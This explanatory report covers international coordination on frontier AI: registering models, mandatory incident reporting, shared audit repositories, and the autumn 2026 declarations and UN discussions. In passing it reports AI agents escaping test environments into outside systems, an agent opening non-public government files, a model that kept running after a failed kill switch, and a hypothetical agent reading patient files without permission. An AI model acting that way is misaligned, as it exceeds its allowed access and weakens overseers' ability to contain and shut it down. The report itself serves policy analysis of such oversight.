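# International coordination on frontier AI: registration before training or release, mandatory incident reporting and shared audit repositories

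## What the three measures are and why states would coordinate them

International coordination on frontier AI is the attempt by governments to oversee the most capable AI models together rather than separately. It centres on three measures. Developers would register a model with an authority before training or releasing it, and they would report serious incidents. Independent testers would put their results in a repository that several states can use. Similar measures exist in other industries. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for national registers of models, notes that governments already keep registers for products in other risky industries. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* compares incident reporting with civil aviation, where investigators rely on preserved records and shared warnings.

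### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, though definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, also defines frontier AI by capability but includes specialised models, robots, and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention). Neither definition contains a number that a company could check before it starts work on a model.

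Legislators have taken that number from the training run, the long computation over a large body of data that sets a model's internal parameters, or weights. A run's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the former US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. On Belfield's figure, a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 is above the EU threshold but would have been below the US one.

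Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Belfield defends using it because a government can know the size of a planned run before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. His argument assumes that capability keeps growing with compute, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because it bears more directly on risk.

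The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its release. A deployer uses the model, or a product built on it, in its own work or services. For example, a hospital is a deployer if its scheduling assistant runs on another company's model. One company can be both. Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer any company that significantly extends an existing model, for instance through further training. Without a rule like this, a heavily altered model could circulate under the original developer's registration, which would no longer describe it accurately.

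Developers often use a model in-house before they release it, and they may never release others. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the best-known incidents of 2026 all happened during testing, before customers had the systems. They include the July escape of OpenAI agents from an evaluation into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A duty that begins at release would have come too late for these incidents.

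Developers can release a model with closed or open weights. If the weights are closed, the model's parameters stay on servers the developer controls, where users send their requests and the developer can switch the model off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the industry leaders. The best of them are therefore inside the frontier by the one-year measure, although Brundage and colleagues design their scheme for closed models.

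Evaluations and audits are easy to confuse. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might give it a practice network and count the machines it breaks into. An audit independently checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. If a company claims that its filters block requests for help with cyberattacks and that few employees can access the model's weights, auditors would want to see the logs and access records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessment today rests on public information and publicly available products, so a "shared audit repository" would probably hold far more evaluations than audits in its first years.

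Governments do some of the testing themselves through AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. France's INESIA brings together existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity, as Finyear reported in *IA : création de l'INESIA*. Several institutes test models jointly through an international network. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems before release, which developers then addressed. This is some evidence that such testing is worth sharing.

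A rule is binding if a treaty or national law requires compliance. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may damage its reputation or lose customers, but the commitment itself gives no authority the power to punish it.

### One model, three records

A register is meant to tell a government what developers are building. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it, or sooner if the developer chose to tell them. According to *AI Model Registries*, a register would also let officials identify the models that a given rule covers and write later rules for models with particular capabilities. Registering a model does not mean the government has approved it. Belfield describes how a notice requirement might later expand into a required risk assessment and then a permit, but a state can require notice without adding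 either.

Incident reports describe what went wrong. A serious incident is an event involving an AI model that caused, or directly threatened, harm above a certain level, which each law sets for itself. The World Internet Conference lists physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and property loss among the consequences that make an event an AI incident. It also wants institutions to share near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are worth reporting because they can expose the same faults as accidents without anyone being harmed.

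The shared audit repository would hold the results of independent tests. Governments and companies that signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration of November 2026, agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a common public repository, as ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

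Each kind of record misses different things. A registration is the developer's own account, and a developer that files before training does not yet know what the finished model will be able to do. Test results cover only the behaviour that testers looked for in the version they had. Incident reports describe real events, but only after they happen and only if somebody notices them. The records are more useful when an official can move from one to another, which requires a common reference.

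In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A registers a model called Tarn. The authority there issues an identifier, A-0412, and everyone who later files anything about Tarn quotes it.

| Record | Who files it, and when | What it contains | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer, in country A, in March, before training | Planned training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, location of the data centre, a contact person, in-house use planned from August | A-0412 |
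| Evaluation result | The AI safety institute of country B, in September | With its safeguards off, the model got out of a sealed test network in 4 of 50 runs | A-0412, version 1 |
| Incident report | A hospital group in country C, in December | An agent in a scheduling product opened patient files without permission | A-0412, version 2 |

The hospital knows the scheduling product by its brand name, so its supplier has to provide the identifier. Once the report includes it, an official in country C can find the developer's contact person and the September test. The official can see that the institute tested version 1 but the hospital was running version 2, which nobody outside the company has examined. The institute in country B, alerted through the same identifier, can test version 2 and add the result. The authority in country A can ask the developer whether it saw anything similar during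 its in-house use from August.

The version number is needed because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If Tarn had open weights, a company that downloaded and retrained it would also need a new identifier that points back to A-0412. The World Internet Conference comes close to this design. It asks that experience from incidents feed back into evaluations, and it suggests common reporting fields, including one for the systems involved. A shared identifier would be a simple way to fill that field.

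### Why the records would have to cross borders

A single country can have its own register, reporting duty and public store of test results. The argument for coordinating them is that a developer may train a model in one country and host it in a second, and the model may do harm in a third. Biometric Update notes that such a system faces different rules in each place. The Paris Call, quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, likewise states, "Frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

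The authority in the third country can question the local deployer, but the developer's test records, and perhaps the servers, are abroad. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal; a government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, Biometric Update reports. The affected public service was Australian, but the developer was American. Many governments are in a similar position. Belfield expected frontier governance to concern only five to ten of the world's largest companies. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, objects that countries without a major AI laboratory are putting these models into government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release them.

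Information also travels badly in the other direction, as the authority that receives an incident report often has no settled way to pass it on. The World Internet Conference examined public evidence on 24 countries, up to 31 August 2026, and found that 14 had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and for sharing standards and evaluation methods. Only 7 had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, which are the kind needed to pass on incident reports. The report selected countries partly for the availability of public information and does not extend the result to others. Some faults spread quickly. The same report names jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) and weaknesses in the software on which agents run, which can recur across platforms far from where they were first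 found.

Access to test results is a related difficulty, as a case in 2026 showed. In June the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that this led to questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. According to SecurityWeek, at the G7 summit that month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an "international forum" to draw up safeguards. A shared audit repository would not have stopped the US from acting, but it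 could have let other governments see at least the non-sensitive evidence and judge whether their own users faced the same risk.

Some people think national rules are enough because states make and enforce legal duties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came close to this view in November 2026. She said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, though she also wanted closer exchange on risk assessment, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).

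As of December 2026, parts of all three measures exist in national law or practice. A comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, summarised by Biometric Update, finds binding duties under California law and the EU AI Act, and a voluntary federal process under US Executive Order 14409. The World Internet Conference finds that 6 of its 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It counts the same number for an indicator that combines AI asset registration, activity audits and anomaly detection, though fewer may well have a register of frontier models. The closest equivalent to a shared audit repository is national and partial. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report that brings together its research on more than 30 frontier systems. The international texts, the Paris Call and the Call for Control of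 Frontier AI Models (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China has signed them.

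## What the international proposals of 2026 ask for

Because the international texts are voluntary, their value depends on exactly what the signatories promised. Critics can check whether a company has kept its promise if it "commits" to publishing test results, but not if it only "recognises the value" of publishing them, because then it has made no promise.

Four initiatives in autumn 2026 addressed cross-border oversight of advanced models: the Call for Control (21 September), an open letter by more than 400 scientists (13 October), an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (28 October) and the Paris Call (9 November). The letter and the two declarations all cover incident reporting, but the strength of their wording varies widely. None of them asks developers to register their models.

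Earlier pledges were also voluntary, and none has become a binding international rule. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. That same year, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers. At the Seoul summit of 2024, sixteen companies said they would have safety frameworks in place by the Paris summit of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed ones. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out the safeguards required if a model reaches a given capability. Bletchley also led to a recurring expert assessment. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has a secretariat from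 the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), released by the Élysée, the French presidency, the signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control in New York during the UN General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to concerns that people at AI companies had raised, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in full, is less than a page long. It calls for action from companies, governments and UN member states in turn.

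One proposal asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The request is addressed to companies rather than legislators, so a company could arguably meet it by requiring tests under its own internal rules. The timing is also a weakness, because a test required only before deployment could have come too late for the testing incidents of 2026.

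The statement calls on governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate" common standards and to strengthen transparency, including through shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It also calls on them to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Most of the signatories lead governments, so they are asking this of themselves. The statement doesn't define a serious incident, say who should receive the reports or set a date.

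The Call's most ambitious request is also its most weakly worded. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. The statement also omits a practical step, because before an institution could convene states about a model, somebody would have to know that the model existed, measure what it could do and report the result. A register and a shared store of test results could do part of that job, but the Call asks for neither.

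The two initiators had not settled where to house the institution. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on reporting by Politico, interprets this as a reference to the White House's reluctance about the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject, since both groups are smaller and more focused. The word "explore" may therefore reflect disagreement about the institution's form as well as diplomatic caution.

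The Call doesn't ask anyone to slow AI development, so a government could sign it without taking a position on a slowdown. The question was under debate in September, when the heads of four leading AI companies publicly endorsed a slowdown in frontier development (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

### The scientists' letter

The open letter of 13 October is narrower but more demanding. It concerns AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Its 463 signatories come from 34 countries and include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations.

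Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models "should immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems", starting by air-gapping the models (isolating them from the internet and every other outside network). An international body should then standardise safer ways of giving models some outside access, and record and track containment failures. Developers and others "must" report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

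This text uses the strongest verb for incident reporting of any published this season, but it has the least authority behind it, since scientists cannot oblige anyone to report. The recommendation to set up the body mentions consulting governments and experts, but it doesn't name a founder or propose a penalty for companies that don't report incidents.

News reports called the proposed record a "registry", which readers could mistake for a registry of models. The scientists want a register of incidents, in which a developer would file a report only if one of its models escaped.

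CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports an objection from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the scientists' call. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The scientists partly agree with him about the causes. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, they call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes could have prevented. If so, better containment is worth having whether or not LeCun is right about existential risks. His argument is a stronger objection to a new international body, because existing cybersecurity rules and agencies might be able to handle engineering failures.

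The other objection came from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Her position is somewhat at odds with the Call for Control, which her own president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. Both can hold if the AI Act is enough for Europe and the new institution is meant for other countries, but the scientists were worried about models that can attack systems abroad from wherever they are tested.

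### The October meeting and the Paris Call

On 28 October Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries. Støre said afterwards that participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about AI, as Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports from the Norwegian government's website. Experts from interested states would look at ways to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The meeting also included countries that were not original signatories, such as Romania, whose foreign minister offered the country's expertise to thematic groups, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). The minister also raised disinformation and military uses of AI, neither of which appears in the Call. Adding topics may draw in more governments, but it also gives the experts more to agree on.

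Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting twelve days later, partly in Paris and partly by video. The prime ministers of the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Unlike the Call for Control, the resulting declaration was signed by companies as well as governments, so the companies made promises in their own name.

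The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) mixes firm and soft wording. The table groups its main provisions by verb.

| Verb in the Paris Call | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| "Commit" | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| "Commit" | Developers | Put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use |
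| "Commit" | All signatories | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| "Commit" | Governments | Offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| "Agree" | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| "Recognize the value" | All signatories | Align the classification of incidents and share timely information about serious ones |
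| "Recognize the need" | Governments | Make sure the law clarifies who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| "Acknowledge" | Developers | The risk that people remove or get around a model's safeguards |

Some of the firm promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside testers little access today could say that this is its existing practice. The promise to comply with national safety standards requires little where those standards are weak, and nothing new in a country whose authorities have set none.

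The shutdown commitment is more concrete, and it covers the period before release, which the Call for Control's testing request may miss. The commitment matters because shutdown can fail. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The signatories promised to have shutdown mechanisms, but the declaration does not require them to test these mechanisms or show anyone that they work.

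For the repository, the signatories "agree to publish", which is a real commitment, but they kept a good deal of discretion. They didn't define which findings are sensitive, and the text lists only what the repository "could" include, such as stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Élysée's communiqué also gives no timetable or system of sanctions, as Libnanews notes. A signatory could therefore publish nothing for a year and say it is still working on the format.

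The section on incidents opens by stating that governments, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but it is less definite about how they would do this. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that a mechanism is needed or what should go through it. The scope is broad, covering serious cyber incidents, incidents in which control of an AI system is at issue, and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

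This is weaker than what one signatory had publicly asked for. On 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the UN Security Council to support fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, with secure channels for sharing information about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The published text does not show who wanted the weaker version.

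### The texts compared, and the missing register

The next table shows which of the measures the two declarations and the letter ask for. The October meeting has no column because it produced a plan for expert talks rather than a list of measures.

| Measure | Call for Control | Scientists' letter | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | No | No | No |
| Testing before release | Yes, under companies' own protocols | No; it asks for isolation of models instead | Independent evaluation where appropriate, with no fixed point before release |
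| Incident reporting | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Containment failures "must" go to a new body | Signatories "recognize the value" of it |
| Shared repository of test results | No | No; only a register of incidents | Yes, for non-sensitive findings |
| New institution | UN members should "explore" one | Yes | Signatories see value in exploring a "cooperation mechanism" |
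| Sanctions | None | None | None |

The Paris Call comes closest to registration with its promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. But a developer could keep that promise by publishing a document on the day of release, without filing anything with an authority.

The idea of registration comes from earlier expert proposals and from national rule-making. Besides the 2024 proposals for national registers, an important source is a statement that scientists issued after a meeting in Venice that year. They proposed that each country set up an AI safety authority to monitor and register AI systems, according to Slashdot's *AI pioneers call for protections against catastrophic risks*. The authorities would work together to define red flags, such as a model's ability to copy itself or deliberately deceive people. The statement also proposed global funds for safety and verification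 research, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies (Fortune, 2024). Its signatories came from countries including the United States, China, Britain, Singapore and Canada.

In this design, national authorities keep the registers and coordinate with one another. That would fit easily under the Call for Control, whose signatories want governments to coordinate standards and perhaps create an institution to convene them. Bengio signed both the Venice statement and the letter of October 2026. The letter doesn't mention registering models, but he may still support the idea. The more likely explanation for the omission is that containment and reporting seemed more urgent after agents broke out of test environments in 2026. A register would have shown governments which models were in testing, but would not by itself have kept them contained.

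### Who signed and who did not

Counts of the Call for Control's signatories vary, partly because some people counted leaders and others counted countries. On the day of the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gave the official figure as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement remained open for endorsement.

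The official Dutch list for the Paris Call, dated 10 November, has nine governments and nine companies. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The first reports were incomplete. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit both gave six countries and ten companies, and Stanciuc included Sakana AI, which is not on the official list. Later in November, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

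Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both of the official lists, of 21 September and 10 November. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were missing from the Call for Control but signed in Paris, while Germany, Australia and Singapore joined the Call for Control but did not sign in Paris. Together the two lists cover 24 countries. Neither includes India, or the United States and China, which lead in building frontier models.

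El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the Call does not explain why Washington and Beijing are absent. Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both countries' interests. The American position is partly on record. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in his speech to the same General Assembly, Fladgate reports, and his administration had already complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation or showed Chinese influence. But the US has not stayed away altogether. Bessent joined the Paris meeting, and two days before the scientists published their letter the administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to CNA. That decision may have done more for independent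 cross-border testing than an American signature would have, but this administration or a later one can reverse it.

Companies could sign the Paris Call, so it covers some American developers without their government's signature. Google and Meta did not sign it, although both had signed the voluntary accord on safety measures at the White House in September. Of the six companies that CNA lists as parties to that accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories. A public repository that depends on Paris Call signatures would start with large gaps.

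Britain's position has shifted the most. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, though the UK was absent from the Call for Control. He then joined the Paris Call. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers committed to "explore" closer work between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation. They also committed to look for ways the two countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums.

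### Criticism of the Paris Call

Most of the criticism concerns enforcement. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes the absence of shared risk limits. Without them, two developers could find the same dangerous capability in their models, both disclose it as promised, and reach opposite decisions about release.

In Canada, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that nobody would follow it up. He argued that voluntary standards had failed before and that Canada needed actual regulators, although he accepted that a non-binding statement signals the government's approach. His argument is strongest in countries that have no AI regulator, because a promise to comply with national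 standards means little there. It is weaker in the EU, where the AI Act already imposes duties on developers. Not all Canadian researchers share his view. BetaKit notes that Hinton and Bengio had been calling for measures of this kind, and LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, supports the declaration.

Macron has since offered something like an answer to these critics, though he was not addressing them. In a video message to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he argued that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX reports. A company that wanted to sell in France or Japan would then have a commercial reason to sign. This would be a sanction of sorts, the only one anyone has attached to the autumn texts, but so far it is only Macron's suggestion. It would also punish companies for refusing to sign rather than for breaking their commitments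 afterwards, so someone would still have to check whether the signatories complied.

### The United Nations track

The institution that Norway and Finland want member states to explore would join a process that began a year earlier. By September 2025 the UN had announced an international scientific panel on AI, similar to the body that assesses climate research for governments, and a "global dialogue" on AI governance. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported at the time that American opposition made concrete results unlikely. It also described a call by more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, for international "red lines" to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call did not specify the lines. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call sets out any red lines, so the deadline will almost certainly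 be missed.

El Balad reports that in September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Scientific Panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier developers and AI safety institutes. He also welcomed the Call for Control and repeated its proposal for an institution that sets standards and enables verification. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, which would help if they ever had to agree on capability thresholds, but it has no role in supervising developers.

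Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, briefed the Security Council on 23 September alongside Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Governments cannot pool or compare reports if each counts different events. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. A narrow ban might win over governments that would never accept general oversight of their developers. The speakers could not commit any state. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the appeals at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

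At the end of the November summit in Bridgetown, which the UN hosted with Barbados, Guterres called existing protections fragmented and asked member states "to begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The request is modest, and his successor will have to pursue it because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said more bluntly that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

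The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December 2026, and the Global Dialogue is due to meet in May 2027. Both are forums for discussion, so member states would have to decide separately to create the kind of institution Støre and Stubb have in mind.

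## What pre-registration would require of developers

None of the autumn texts calls for developers to register models, so the details must come from expert proposals and from national rules that resemble registration. The fullest design is in *AI Model Registries*, the 2024 proposal for national registers. It deals with registers run by individual governments, but governments that wanted their registers to work together would face the same choices.

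### A registration, step by step

Developers need to be able to check for themselves whether they have to register a model. Under the proposal, they would have to register any model that meets at least one of four criteria. The first three are at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and at least 10¹² parameters active at once while the model runs. The fourth is a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models that learned mainly from data on a dangerous field or have been shown to make such a field easier to enter. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and an AI model's ability to copy or improve itself. The numbers are examples, chosen to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation.

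The filing is due before the public gets access to the model, whether people download it or use it over the internet. An earlier filing would give officials more time, but the developer would know less about what the model can do or how much compute the later stages of training will take. Developers also build many models that they never release. Other industries often have to file earlier. In the United States, companies register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacture, so that the authority knows about the product before it can harm the public.

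Much of the filing is ordinary company information, such as a legal name, a registered address, an emergency contact and a separate name for each version of the model. The technical part covers the number of parameters, the compute used in training and retraining, the hardware, a high-level description of the design, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. The developer also states whether the weights are open, how it protects them, what tests it ran and how it monitors the model after release. The developer already has nearly all of this information. The proposal deliberately requires no new tests, so a developer could apparently file a complete registration without ever having checked whether its model could carry out a cyberattack.

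The national government would receive the filing and run the register with little outsourcing. *AI Model Registries* suggests that one country could recognise a registration made in another, which would spare a developer with customers in many countries from filing the same facts in each. Recognition only works if the countries ask for roughly the same information. A country that wants to know where the training data came from gains little from accepting a foreign filing that omits that information.

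After filing, the developer can release the model, because the authority has no power to refuse. The authority can ask questions, check whether other rules apply to the model and call the emergency contact if something goes wrong. Apart from fines, the main pressure on developers would come from their customers. Businesses would have to verify that any frontier model they use is on the register, so a developer that failed to file would lose sales.

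Developers would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year, and decide whether each new version needs its own filing. Because versions can multiply quickly, the proposal lets developers register families of models. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was a family of eight models at publication, and by 2024 at least fifty models went by that name. A new version needs a full filing only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by some margin, for example 20%, in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, the developer just adds the version's name. After two years, a new model has to start a new family, because better methods may by then have made models of the same size far more capable.

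Developers would have a reason to put everything they build into one family. To discourage this, any rule that one version triggers would apply to the whole family. The 20% margin would also let a developer release three versions in a row, each 15% larger than the one before, and end up 52% above the registered model without making a full filing. The half-yearly update should reveal this, but only after people have been using the larger models for months.

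### Filing earlier, or asking for permission

Belfield would have developers notify the government before starting a training run. He argues that this is a light burden. A frontier run takes months and a large share of a company's chips, and in 2024 only a few companies could do one, and only once or twice a year. These companies already plan their runs carefully, so they would mostly be sharing work they had already done.

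Belfield gives examples of stricter steps that might follow. A risk assessment could be a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the "safety cases" that nuclear plant operators write. It would cover the capabilities the developer expects, its security and its testing plans. A later permit would resemble the advance approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some biological experiments. He also describes a "release gate", at which officials would use independent tests to decide whether the developer may release the finished model or must first add safeguards or train it further. Companies would have a strong reason to take part if governments required it for access to large numbers of advanced chips.

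*AI Model Registries*, by contrast, presents the register as a source of evidence for future rules and denies that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A developer willing to register might resist if it expected registration to become a permit requirement, so governments would probably have to say at the start which they intend.

Registration could begin even earlier, with research plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. Such an agreement would make some research illegal. Organisations doing research close to what is banned, including today's leading developers, would file their research plans with an authority, which would check the plans for banned work. Software could do much of the checking, so the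 process could be much faster than medical research ethics reviews.

Scher expects pre-registration to prevent mainly accidental violations, since anyone who wants to do forbidden research will not file. It would still take away an excuse, because if a laboratory turned out to be doing banned work, either the authority had misjudged the plan or the laboratory had bypassed the process. But even researchers find it hard to predict where their work will lead.

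The case for registering research plans is that notification of training runs misses much of the research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip. That is around 10²¹ FLOP, ten thousand times below the EU's threshold. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and the larger experiments needed to confirm them are easier to notice. Registering research plans would make most sense if governments had banned some of the research. They have not agreed to do so, and neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call proposes a ban.

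Approval, or licensing, differs from all of these because the developer has to wait for an answer. *AI Model Registries* rejects it for a first register, arguing that safety tests are still immature and that officials would be enforcing standards whose effects nobody understands well. A plan Anthropic published in June 2026 goes further than the registry proposal. As Khan (2026) describes it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, testing would follow the example of the US aviation regulator, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

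According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco, whose comparison of national rules came up earlier, proposes duties that stop short of a licence. Developers would have to notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and limit who can use the model, but only if it has serious cyber capability and people are foreseeably exposed to it. This restriction would spare smaller developers and security researchers from broad requirements that they might struggle to meet, but somebody would first have to measure the model's cyber capability.

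### What existing rules require

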